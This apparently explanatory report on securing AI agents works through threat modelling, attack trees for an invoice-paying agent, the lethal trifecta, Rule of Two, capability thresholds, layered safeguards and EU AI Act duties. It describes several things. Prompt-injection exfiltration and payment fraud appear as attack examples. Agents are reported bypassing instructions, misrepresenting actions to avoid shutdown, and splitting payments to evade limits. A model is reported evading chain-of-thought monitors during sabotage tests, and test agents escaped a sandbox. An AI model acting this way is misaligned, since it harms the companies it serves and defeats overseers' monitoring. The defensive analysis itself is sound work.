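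OWASP warns that STRIDE came out of traditional software and needs extending for AI. An attacker usually needs to find a programming mistake to gain more privileges in a traditional program, but may need only a persuasive sentence to gain them through an agent. OWASP points to MAESTRO, an extension of STRIDE for examining an agent layer by layer, and to MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems. In its separate Top 10 for agentic applications, OWASP (2025) ranks "agent goal hijack" first and cites hidden prompts that turned office assistants into tools for stealing data.

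Engineers can use a checklist to find threats, but not to decide which to deal with first. For that they can draw an attack tree, a method the security writer Bruce Schneier popularised in 1999. The attacker's goal goes at the top, and the ways of reaching it branch out below. If a branch has several steps, its cost is the sum of their costs. The cost of reaching the goal is the cost of the cheapest branch. A tree for stealing the construction company's money might look like this, with invented prices:

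- **Goal:** the company's money reaches a criminal's account.
  - The agent pays an unknown account. The criminal gets the model to obey an email ($500) and opens an account to receive the money ($1,000), which makes $1,500.
  - The agent changes a supplier's account number and later pays a genuine invoice. The criminal also has to identify a suitable supplier ($500), which makes $2,000.
  - A clerk changes the account number after a series of forged calls and letters ($10,000). With the receiving account, this makes $11,000.
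  - The criminal steals the agent's bank credentials ($20,000) and doesn't need the model. With the receiving account, this makes $21,000.

The criminal will take the $1,500 route. A good filter might make the model four times as expensive to fool, which raises the cheapest attack to $3,000. That will not discourage anyone trying to steal $100,000. If code stops the agent from paying unknown accounts and from editing the register, the first two branches are removed and the cheapest attack costs $11,000. That attack may still be worthwhile, so the company should next train its clerks to telephone suppliers on a number it already has on file.

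### Which actions need hard enforcement

For each of the agent's actions, the engineers can now ask what would happen if a criminal had chosen it. If he controlled how the agent sorts emails, he could cause some confusion. If he controlled its answers about payment dates, he could annoy suppliers and waste a clerk's afternoon. Filters are good enough for these actions because somebody can notice the mistake and correct it easily.

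Payments are different because the company may never recover the money. The engineers put a monitor between the agent and the bank. It releases a payment only if the account is in the register, the company has approved the purchase order, and the total paid on that order would not exceed the agreed price. The engineers also remove the agent's permission to edit the register and give that job to a clerk. They move the confidential prices to a folder the agent cannot open, and use code to give the agent only the purchase order for the invoice it is processing.

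With these few rules, the company can guarantee that no email will make the agent pay an account outside the register or pay more than the company agreed to spend. The guarantee holds only if the register and the purchase orders are correct and the agent has no other way to reach the bank. It doesn't stop a supplier from delivering poor concrete and charging the full price.

The monitor has to check every payment. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a customer-service agent whose permissions the system checks only at startup. After an attacker takes over a scheduling component connected to it, the agent keeps relying on the old decisions and gives the attacker access to account functions. A valid login does not replace these checks. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) explains that a credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which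 actions anyone has authorised. The bank will accept a fraudulent payment from the construction company's agent as readily as a genuine one, because both arrive with the right credentials.

### The risk that remains

After adding these safeguards, the company has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. Amer and colleagues' minimum for the expected loss per use helps with this decision. It is the product of the chance that a use is hostile (α), the attacker's chance of success (σ) and the smallest loss from a violation (λ).

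Suppose, using invented figures, that one in 10,000 of the company's million emails a year is hostile and that 5 per cent of those succeed. The agent then faces 100 attacks a year and commits five violations. If each violation is a misleading reply that costs $200 to sort out, the company loses $1,000 a year, or a tenth of a cent per email, and spending much to prevent that would be foolish. If each violation instead sends away $50 million that the company was holding for a large project, the company loses $250 million a year, or $250 for every email the agent reads.

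The filter is equally good in both cases. To cut the larger loss to $1,000 a year by improving the filter alone, the company would have to reduce the attacker's chance of success from 5 per cent to one in five million. To be 95 per cent confident in that figure, a tester would need to see about 15 million attacks fail in a row, and those attacks would have to resemble the ones real criminals will try. No company can obtain that evidence. The company can instead write the payment rule, which reduces σ to zero for payments to unknown accounts, or lower λ by limiting how much money the agent can reach.

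The result depends on α, σ and λ, which Amer and colleagues point out are assumptions. They also note that a guard that always stops one attacker may still let another through. The three quantities also affect each other. If criminals learn that the agent controls $50 million, more of them will write to it. If each email has an independent 5 per cent chance of working, a criminal who keeps trying and sends 20 has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing designs, such as the same agent with and without the payment rule, than for forecasting losses.

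If the remaining risk is too high, the company may have to give up the idea, as David C advises. He also warns buyers about any product whose vendor claims it can "stop" prompt injection. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, including the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, go further and say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, this would rule out an agent that pays bills. The company could reply that its payment rule makes the task low-risk, because the agent can pay only what the company has already agreed to pay. That argument seems fair for the payments, but only if somebody has checked that the rule covers every way the agent can reach the bank.

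### Two quick tests

Many developers will never draw an attack tree, so security specialists have proposed shorter tests. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. If an agent has all three, an attacker can plant an instruction in the content that gets the agent to collect the data and send it out. Willison describes a single tool for the programming site GitHub that had all three. It could read public comments that anyone could write, open private code, and publish changes that others could see.

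The third element is easy to miss because an agent can communicate without sending a message. If it loads an image from an attacker's website, it can put stolen data in the image's address. A link that the user clicks can carry data in the same way. Willison advises people who assemble their own agents to avoid the combination. He distrusts filters whose vendors say they catch 95 per cent of attacks, since he considers that rate a failing grade in web security.

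The trifecta is a test for data theft. The construction company could pass it and still lose money, because an agent can pay false invoices without revealing anything private. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea and covers such cases. It allows an agent no more than two of the following properties in one session unless a person or another reliable check supervises it.

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
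- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it changes something or communicates externally.

The construction company's original design had all three. The company could remove A by letting the agent read only emails from trusted senders, but a criminal who broke into a supplier's mailbox would then count as trusted. It could remove B by cutting the agent off from the bank and the company's records, but then the agent could not do its job. The remaining choice is to restrict C, so that the agent pays only accounts in the register or waits for a person to approve each payment. Meta also restricts C for a travel assistant that searches the web and holds a customer's private details. The assistant must ask before it books anything, and it may not visit web addresses it has composed itself.

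An agent's properties can also change during a session. In Meta's example, an agent first browses the internet without access to private data, then permanently loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. An attacker may have planted an instruction while the agent was browsing, but the agent can no longer send the attacker anything.

Meta says that following the rule deterministically reduces the severity of the risks, but the benefit depends on how the developer removes the third property. Code that limits payments to the register gives a guarantee, but human approval does not, because users may, as Meta acknowledges, confirm warnings blindly. The rule also doesn't account for how much an attacker could gain. A choir's newsletter assistant that reads incoming emails, holds members' addresses and sends messages has all three properties, as the construction company's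 agent did. Both tests are good at finding settings that deserve a closer look, but an operator still needs to estimate the loss before deciding that a setting needs a guarantee.

### Giving every source a level of trust

David C passes on a principle from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, another commentator. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A company would not let a stranger use its payment system, so a model reading a stranger's email should not be able to use it either.

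Glukhov and colleagues had already worked out a formal version in 2023, based on 1970s computer science methods for controlling access to data. They divide a system into subjects that give instructions, tools that carry them out, and objects that hold data. Users are subjects. A model is both a subject and a tool, because it takes instructions from people and gives instructions to other programs. The designer assigns a level of trust to each subject, tool and object, and applies four rules.

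1. A tool carries out instructions only from subjects at its own level or higher.
2. Subjects and tools take in data only from objects at their own level or higher.
3. Subjects and tools change only objects at their own level or lower.
4. Subjects create new tools and objects only at their own level or lower.

Together, the rules let information flow only from higher levels to lower ones, so a less trusted source cannot corrupt a more trusted one. At the construction company, strangers' emails would have a low level, and the register and the payment tool would have a high one. A model with a high level could use the payment tool but not read the emails, while a model with a low level could read the emails but not use the payment tool or change the register. This would protect the money, but nobody could get an invoice paid by emailing it.

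Glukhov and colleagues accept that their rules are too restrictive for most practical systems, so they allow exceptions for text in an approved form. One example is a payment reminder with blanks for the sender's name, the invoice number and the due date. The low-level model could fill in this form from an email, and the high-level side would receive only the form, so a hidden instruction elsewhere in the email would never reach it. The criminal could still get a false invoice number into the form, so code would have to compare the number with the company's purchase orders. Engineers have since built systems that separate trusted from untrusted data in a similar way.

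These rules protect data from corruption but do not keep it secret. Because information may flow downwards, a high-level model could copy confidential prices into a low-level email. Glukhov and colleagues say that designers can adapt the framework to protect secrets by restricting the downward flow. If a company forbids flow in both directions, its levels can hardly exchange anything, so it should reserve such strict rules for the few assets that justify them.

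### Attackers nobody thought of

A threat model leaves out any attacker its writers didn't think of. The construction company's engineers thought of criminals, suppliers and clerks, but they might overlook the firm that makes their invoice scanner. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe an attack of this kind on a procurement agent with access to email, contracts and financial systems. The attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses and thereby gains the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments. Because the agent's own identity appears in the logs, the records look legitimate and the company is slow to notice.

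The best reply is to rely less on the list of attackers. If engineers assume that anyone might control the model's output, they can examine what each tool allows without knowing who will misuse it. The payment monitor would block a payment to an unknown account whether the instruction came from an email, a clerk or a compromised scanner. Engineers still have to know every tool and how the tools work together. OWASP warns that an agent can get around restrictions on individual tools by combining the tools, for example by fetching sensitive data with one and including it in a reply that the user can see.

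Logging can reveal some of what the engineers missed. David C expects attackers to need several attempts, so a run of failed tool calls may alert the company to a criminal who spends a week refining his emails. Logging does little about a transfer that succeeds on the first attempt, and according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, problems are harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review their actions.

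### Harm without an attacker

Some harm involves no attacker. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners give the example of an agent assigned to keep a computer system running as much as possible. It follows its instructions literally and turns off security updates because they require restarts. The agencies also warn that agents may bypass their instructions to achieve an objective, or misrepresent their actions to avoid being shut down.

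An operator who looked only for hostile inputs would miss these cases. One of Meta's examples is an agent that writes and runs code on a company's internal systems, with filters that keep out untrustworthy data. The agent satisfies the Rule of Two because it lacks property A, but it can still damage the systems by mistake. Meta says the rule does not protect against agents' mistakes.

The loss calculation has the same gap, since α counts only hostile uses. If the agent broke a rule unprompted while handling one in 100,000 of the construction company's ordinary emails, that would add about ten violations a year to the five that attackers cause. A company that counted only attacks would therefore miss two-thirds of the total.

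Defenders of the security approach can answer that engineers should treat the model as a possible attacker with every permission the company gave it. Suppose a manager tells the agent to clear all overdue invoices by Friday, and it finds that one of them exceeds the agreed price. It might try to pay the bill in several smaller amounts. The monitor would still stop the agent, because it adds up everything the company has paid on the order. Engineers who thought only about outsiders might well have limited only the size of each payment, which would not stop the agent from splitting the bill.

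This answer works for harms that an attacker might also want, such as a wrongful payment, but it helps less with harms that would benefit nobody, such as a failure to restart a computer. An attack tree starts from an attacker's goal, so few engineers would find the second kind of harm by using one. A hazard analysis is more likely to find it because it starts from the loss and works back to possible causes. An operator therefore needs both methods, even if the same few lines of code prevent both the accident and the attack.

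Treating the model as an attacker also requires considering how skilled it is. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that agents may develop abilities their designers did not anticipate and may combine tools in unexpected sequences. A weak model trying to pay an invoice will probably use the payment tool, where the monitor can check it. A more capable one might bypass the monitor by finding a route to the bank that the company's engineers did not know about.

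## Deciding by what the model is capable of

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable language models, decide how strictly to protect a model by testing how much harm it could help someone do. A model that lacks useful knowledge about weapons cannot help a terrorist make one, even if he jailbreaks it. Once a later model has enough knowledge to help him, the developer has to rely on safeguards instead. OpenAI wrote in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that its models' limitations had so far made them safe to deploy in the areas that worried it most, and that it expected this to change soon.

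Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework in which they identify capabilities that could lead to a catastrophe, set a threshold for each, and require stronger safeguards once a model crosses it. These frameworks cover only extreme harms. OpenAI, for example, counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

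### How developers define a threshold

A threshold usually specifies who is using the model and what the model would enable them to do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon capable of catastrophic damage and use it. CB-2 concerns a team with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs that wants to develop a new weapon that could do as much damage as COVID-19. Such a team would normally have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world, and a model reaches CB-2 if it could take that specialist's place.

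OpenAI also uses two levels, High and Critical. A High model makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and a Critical model creates a new one.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production process without a person |
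| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a general goal |

OpenAI measures how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools that existed in 2021. Without a fixed baseline, a developer could excuse every new model as only slightly more helpful than the last.

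When a model reaches High, OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing it. At Critical, OpenAI also requires them during development, because its own staff could misuse the model or the model could do harm without anyone asking it to. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels and starts applying safeguards before a model reaches them (Google DeepMind, 2025). In April 2026, it added "tracked" levels in some areas.

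### Testing for dangerous capabilities

OpenAI tests a version of its model that almost never refuses, with the best settings and supporting software available, because testing the version it plans to sell might show only that the model refuses dangerous requests. If OpenAI planned to publish the model's weights, it would also retrain the model for the test, since anyone could then do the same.

OpenAI starts with automated tests and decides in advance what score would suggest that a model has crossed a threshold. If the results are unclear, it can call in outside experts or commission laboratory studies. A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, then weighs all the evidence. The company regards the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since users may later find ways to get more out of it.

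Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability much more easily than they can show that it lacks one. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and that the judgement was more subjective than the company would like. Anthropic's current policy doesn't specify in detail which tests determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic instead asks developers to argue that their models are safe, and admits that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good argument.

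### What counts as sufficient protection

None of the three developers promises to prevent all misuse of its models. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm". At CB-1, Anthropic wants "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. It expects to meet this standard continuously, but says it "cannot make guarantees about an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers". Google DeepMind's assessments include "explicit determinations of risk acceptability", which also implies that some risk remains.

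AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI's standard is almost empty, because "sufficiently" minimising a risk would be the right standard for any dangerous capability. OpenAI does require its staff to name a safeguard for each way a deployment could lead to severe harm, choose how to measure how well it works, and set a level it has to reach. But the framework doesn't specify that level, so outsiders have no figure to check OpenAI's safeguards against, unlike the clinic's engineers, who could check a dose limit against a target of one failure in 500.

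### Two decisions in September 2026

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains why the company decided that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that became known more recently. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a trial led by experts, it also built an attack that took control of a computer when a well-defended browser opened a file.

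The 2025 framework specified no safeguards for the Critical level and required the company to halt development of any model at that level until safeguards were specified. OpenAI began tightening its controls before it was sure Astra was at that level. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company decided on 7 August that Astra might be at the Critical level and began monitoring all of the model's tool use. A significant number of training runs and tests stayed on hold until they met new security rules, while others continued.

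By 1 September OpenAI had set two requirements for Astra's safeguards. They must "robustly prevent" criminals from using the model for the most serious attacks, and they must quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes by itself. OpenAI judged the safeguards good enough for release. The model alone does not guarantee the first requirement, since it refused only 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests in OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, so the company also depends on its other safeguards. OpenAI limited access too. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the standard version refuses advanced security tasks, such as writing a demonstration attack, and that at first only a group of testers could use Astra for them.

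The same month, Anthropic decided to treat Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The two differ mainly in which attackers the safeguards have to stop. At CB-1, a safeguard may be adequate if it stops a lone graduate, even if a well-funded team could get round it. At CB-2, Anthropic recommends that developers make reliable jailbreaks unlikely even for such a team, but this recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone. Its own plan for CB-2 is to extend protections at least as strong as those for CB-1 to more uses of the model.

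### Limiting who may use a capability

Suppose a bank hires a security consultant to break into its website before a criminal does. If she and a criminal each asked a model to write an attack on the same flaw in the bank's server, the model would give both the same code. A filter that reads only the request and the answer cannot tell the two apart, so it must either obstruct the consultant or help the criminal.

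The developer can instead check who is asking. Its staff verify the consultant's identity and employer, then add her account to a list. Ordinary code can guarantee that only accounts on the list reach the less restricted service, whereas no filter can reliably tell whether a request is malicious. The guarantee covers only which accounts get access, though. The consultant may be dishonest, or a thief may steal her password.

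Developers openly use access limits for this purpose. OpenAI accepts "trust-based access" as one way to argue that it has reduced a risk enough, alongside evidence that the model resists jailbreaks and that monitors catch misuse. In plans published in 2024, Anthropic described vetting customers as a "compensating control" for cases where it relaxes its usual safeguards. A virologist developing a vaccine might need such an exemption because her questions could resemble those of someone making a weapon.

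How much a developer gains from an access list depends on what everyone else can use. The public can use Astra, which has the dangerous skills, and OpenAI relies on refusals and filters to stop people from using those skills. A good enough jailbreak could therefore give someone who is not on the list some of the capabilities the testers have. OpenAI restricted a later model more tightly. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November 2026 the company released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, only to a small group of vetted customers. If the access check works, nobody else can jailbreak GPT-6 Cyber, because they cannot send it messages.

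Honest users outside the group are worse off. OpenAI says its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. A volunteer who maintains a less famous program might benefit from the same help but have no employer to vouch for him.

### Several imperfect layers

Developers combine several safeguards for a model that the public can use, an approach engineers call defence in depth. Anthropic's 2024 plan had four layers. Access controls would match the safeguards to the customer, and classifiers would check requests and answers in real time. Slower, more thorough classifiers would review conversations afterwards. Staff would also look for new jailbreaks and retrain the classifiers to block them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) makes the general argument for this approach, which is that if one layer fails, another may prevent the harm,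 limit it or alert somebody who can intervene.

The argument is strong partly because the alternative is poor. Amer and colleagues proved that many policies about meaning have no exact guard, and a rule against helping people make weapons is likely to be one of them. A developer that insisted on a guarantee would have to withdraw the model or restrict it to a few approved answers. With layers, it can keep the model useful while making misuse harder.

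As with the clinic's layers, how well filters protect together depends on whether they fail independently. If they do, two filters that each miss 1 per cent of harmful requests together let through only 0.01 per cent. The combined miss rate is the first filter's miss rate multiplied by the share of those missed requests that the second filter also misses. If the second filter misses everything the first one does, the combined rate stays at 1 per cent.

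Even a rare shared weakness makes a large difference. Suppose one harmful request in 100 uses a disguise that was in neither filter's training data, and each filter misses half of these. Each also misses 0.5 per cent of ordinary harmful requests, so it misses about 1 per cent of harmful requests overall. But a quarter of the disguised requests get past both filters, so together the filters miss about 0.25 per cent of all harmful requests. That is 25 times the 0.01 per cent we would get by multiplying their separate miss rates. An attacker who learns the disguise will use it every time and get past both filters on one attempt in four.

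A layer can also depend on the thing it is meant to check. OpenAI's monitors read Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to write incriminating things there, and that it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. If training fails to make a model well behaved, the same failure might also make its written reasoning less honest, so both layers, training and monitoring, would fail at once.

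### Raising the cost and limiting the damage

Layers of defence can help even when an attacker will eventually get through. Suppose each attempt to jailbreak a chatbot has a 1 per cent chance of success, and each failed attempt has a 20 per cent chance of getting the account banned. The chance that an account succeeds before it is banned is *s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*d*), where *s* is the chance of success and *d* is the chance of a ban after a failure. Here that is just under 5 per cent, so the attacker would need about 21 accounts on average. Without bans, he would need only one account and about 100 attempts on average. If the developer also checks identity documents, the attacker needs about 21 convincing identities, which might well stop an angry student but would be little obstacle to an intelligence agency.

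Developers can also reduce the damage by reacting quickly. OpenAI describes a monitoring system for its research in which small detectors check the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. If the alert is among the most serious and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they should pause the work. An agent could therefore act for about an hour after the system first detects a problem.

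Detection and response work best against harms that build up slowly or need continued help from the model. Responding within an hour may be soon enough to stop a break-in that takes days, but it is too late if the agent has already published a stolen file or a user has read the instructions he needed for a weapon. A developer should therefore rely less on detection and response to prevent harm from knowledge that somebody can copy and keep.

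### Turning an attacker's effort into a risk

A developer still has to decide whether its layers of safeguards are good enough. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere, shows how a developer could use numbers to argue that they are. First, a red team measures how much effort it takes to get dangerous help from the protected model. The developer then uses that measurement in a mathematical model to estimate how many would-be attackers would give up and how much harm the others would do.

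In an invented example, 100 people a year would try to use a chatbot for an attack they could not manage otherwise. If the chatbot helped them freely, each would have a one in 1,000 chance of carrying it out, so the developer should expect one attack every ten years. The red team finds that the safeguards take 200 hours to beat, and the developer estimates that only five of the 100 people would persist for that long. The safeguards therefore reduce the expected rate to one attack every 200 years.

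Now someone publishes a jailbreak that cuts the effort to 20 hours, and the developer estimates that 50 people would persist. The rate rises tenfold, to one attack in 20 years, for as long as the jailbreak works. If the developer fixes it within a week, the expected number of attacks over that year rises from 0.005 to about 0.006. If the developer does nothing for a year, the number rises to 0.05. The developer can therefore use the calculation to decide how quickly it must fix a jailbreak, as well as whether to release the model.

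The method is better than simply claiming that the safeguards are strong, because a critic can dispute each number. But even a very good safety case supports only an estimate of risk, not a guarantee, because some of the numbers are very hard to know. A red team can measure its own hours, but nobody has good data on how many people want to commit mass murder with a chatbot's help or how soon they would give up. The red team may also be less skilled than the attackers. One of Anthropic's goals for its most capable models is to have an internal team that is better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its established public reward programmes combined.

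### Developers judging themselves

The company that sells a model also chooses the thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether its safeguards are adequate. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision and can act without the Safety Advisory Group, although the board may reverse it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide together.

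A company can also change its rules. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now argues that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development. If it has a significant lead over its competitors, it promises to delay its most capable models until it can make a strong safety argument. That reasoning may be right, but it means the safeguards a model gets depend partly on what rival companies do.

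Developers have answered this criticism by letting outsiders examine their work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, four organisations that study AI models, would independently assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Anthropic bars anyone with a financial interest in the company from reviewing its risk reports, but it requires an external review only in certain circumstances, such as when a report on a highly capable model leaves out important information. This helps because outside experts can expose a bad argument, but they cannot stop a release. Anthropic thinks that third parties should ultimately decide which safety arguments are adequate, which would probably require legislation.

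### What capability leaves out

A capability threshold is also a poor guide to how a particular customer will use the model. The construction company's accounts agent could send $50 million to a criminal even if its model is far below every threshold. That loss might bankrupt the company, but it is thousands of times smaller than the harms that OpenAI's framework covers.

Developers can fairly reply that they sell the same model to many customers and cannot inspect every payment system. They do take some account of deployment. OpenAI, for instance, assesses safeguards for each planned release and reassesses them if conditions change significantly, such as when it lets customers retrain the model. Capability thresholds are therefore a reasonable way for a developer to decide how to protect the public from catastrophic misuse, but the construction company still needs to work out what its own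 agent could do with its bank account.

Capability still matters to the construction company, because the guarantee on its payments depends on the agent being unable to tamper with the monitor or get around it. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely only on sandboxes (closed environments for running programs) to contain highly capable models. OpenAI's framework suggests "canary evaluations", in which testers see whether a model can break through deliberately weakened versions of the security controls. If it can't, that is some reason to trust the full-strength controls. The construction company would need a test like this if it replaced its agent's model with one as capable as Astra, even if the code that checks payments stayed the same.

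## What laws and official guidance require in particular settings

Frontier developers choose their own capability thresholds, but governments set rules for many uses of AI and usually classify systems by how people use them. In the EU, a bank faces strict rules if it uses a model to decide who gets a loan, but very few if it uses the same model to summarise meetings.

A law can require the bank to follow a process, such as testing the model before using it. It can require a level of performance, such as wrongly rejecting no more than 1 per cent of applicants. Or it can require a guarantee, for example that the system cannot reject anyone until a member of staff has signed the decision. The EU's AI Act and recent guidance from the United States and its allies mostly require processes. They usually let the company choose the level of performance, and they come close to requiring a guarantee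 only in a few rules about actions.

### How the EU sorts AI systems

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few practices, such as using AI to manipulate people in ways likely to cause them significant harm. Apart from these bans, its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and a system can qualify as high-risk in two ways.

One way a system qualifies as high-risk is by being a product, or a safety component of a product, that an outside body must assess before sale under certain EU product-safety laws. The original Act defined a safety component as a part that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. Software that stops a lift from moving while its doors are open would be an example. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) describes the safety component concept as crucial to classification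 and adjusts its scope, so a manufacturer near the boundary should check the new definition.

The other way a system can be classed as high-risk is through Annex III of the Act, which lists certain uses in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, the courts and elections. The list includes models that recruiters use to filter CVs. A listed system can be exempt if it does only a narrow or preparatory task, but not if it profiles people.

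The list covers risks to people's safety and rights more than risks to a company's money. Paying invoices isn't on it, even though the construction company's accounts agent could lose $50 million. Answering a law firm's email isn't on it either, although helping a judge research the law is. Data-protection law would still apply if the firm leaked a client's file, but it requires security appropriate to the risk rather than perfect security. A system that isn't legally high-risk may therefore still need a guarantee.

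The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for systems built into regulated products from 2 August 2027. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the amendment moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The delay does not cover the whole Act, and the National Law Review warns companies against treating it as a general pause in European AI regulation.

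### Acceptable risk

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to identify foreseeable risks and take measures against them. According to the European Commission's *Article 9*, those measures must ensure that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". It must then control the risks it cannot eliminate, and give users the information and, where appropriate, the training they need.

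This mainly requires a process, and it assumes that some risk will remain. But the words "technically feasible" could require more where a guarantee is available. Suppose a company sells dosing software like the clinic's and relies on a second model to catch overdoses. If a few lines of code could block every weekly dose above 25 milligrams, the company would struggle to argue that it had reduced the risk as far as was technically feasible. No court has decided such a case, since these duties do not apply yet.

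It is less clear how much a provider must spend. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* criticised the Commission's original draft as unworkable and supported amendments that would have let providers consider reasonableness and weigh costs against benefits. In the final Act, the sentence on acceptable risk does not include the word "reasonably". *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting the Act using the principle that a risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. That principle would let the software company reject a safeguard that cost grossly more than it was worth, even though a literal reading of "technically feasible" might require it.

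Article 9 also requires providers to test their systems against measures and probability thresholds that they set in advance. A regulator can later dispute a provider's choice of threshold, but the Act contains no figure to compare it with.

### Human oversight and robustness

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware that they may trust it too much, override its output and stop it. For most systems, nobody has to approve each decision. A recruiter could let a model sort 1,000 CVs, as long as she can examine the results and reverse them.

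The Act goes further for remote biometric identification, which includes picking a person out of a crowd by comparing faces with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate. This rule is about as close as the Act comes to requiring a guarantee. Ordinary code could enforce it by blocking action until two authorised accounts had confirmed the match, but could not verify that either person had looked carefully at the faces.

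Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. The provider must state the system's measured accuracy in the instructions for use. It must also take measures, suited to the circumstances and the risks, to make the system resilient against outsiders who try to alter its output. An applicant who hid a line in his CV, as David C imagined, would be making such an attempt on the recruiter's model.

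Article 15 sets this performance requirement without a numerical threshold, so it does not specify whether one hidden line in 100 may succeed or one in a million. European standards may eventually fill part of this gap, because the Act presumes that a provider that follows an officially recognised standard complies with the requirements it covers. Until then, two recruiters could both claim "appropriate" robustness even if one's model is ten times as easy to fool as the other's.

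### Medical devices

Makers of riskier medical devices face a stricter check because someone outside the company examines the evidence before sale. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software that informs treatment decisions belongs in the highest risk class if those decisions could cause death. A company that sold the clinic's methotrexate software in the EU would therefore need an independent organisation, called a notified body, to assess it, whereas the AI Act lets providers of most Annex III systems assess themselves. The company would have to satisfy both laws because, according to the Council of the EU's text of the amendment, the AI Act applies to such products together with product-safety law.

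Both laws allow software that can cause some harm. The Medical Device Regulation requires the risks to be acceptable when weighed against the benefits to patients. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration looks for "reasonable assurance" that the riskiest devices are safe and effective. In principle, a regulator could approve dosing software that causes one overdose in ten years if it prevents twenty.

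A language model also complicates this kind of approval, because the reviewers assess a particular version. If the company replaces the model with a newer one, the software may make mistakes that the old version never made. The Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers submit a plan for certain changes in advance, so they don't have to apply again for each one. Such a plan works best when the manufacturer can specify tests that the changed software must pass. For the 25-milligram limit, the manufacturer could run the same checks on the same code.

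### Joint guidance on agents

Agents that pay invoices or manage computers often fall outside the high-risk categories, so their operators have to look to official advice. On 30 April 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners published guidance that sorts the risks of agents into five kinds.

| Kind of risk | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Privilege | An email assistant can write to every inbox in a company when it needs access to only one |
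| Design and configuration | An outdated list of permitted commands lets an agent do things its operator no longer wants |
| Behaviour | An agent finds a shortcut that meets its goal but defeats the purpose |
| Structural | One agent invents a fact, and the next agent accepts it as true |
| Accountability | Several agents handle a payment together, and nobody can work out which one made the mistake |

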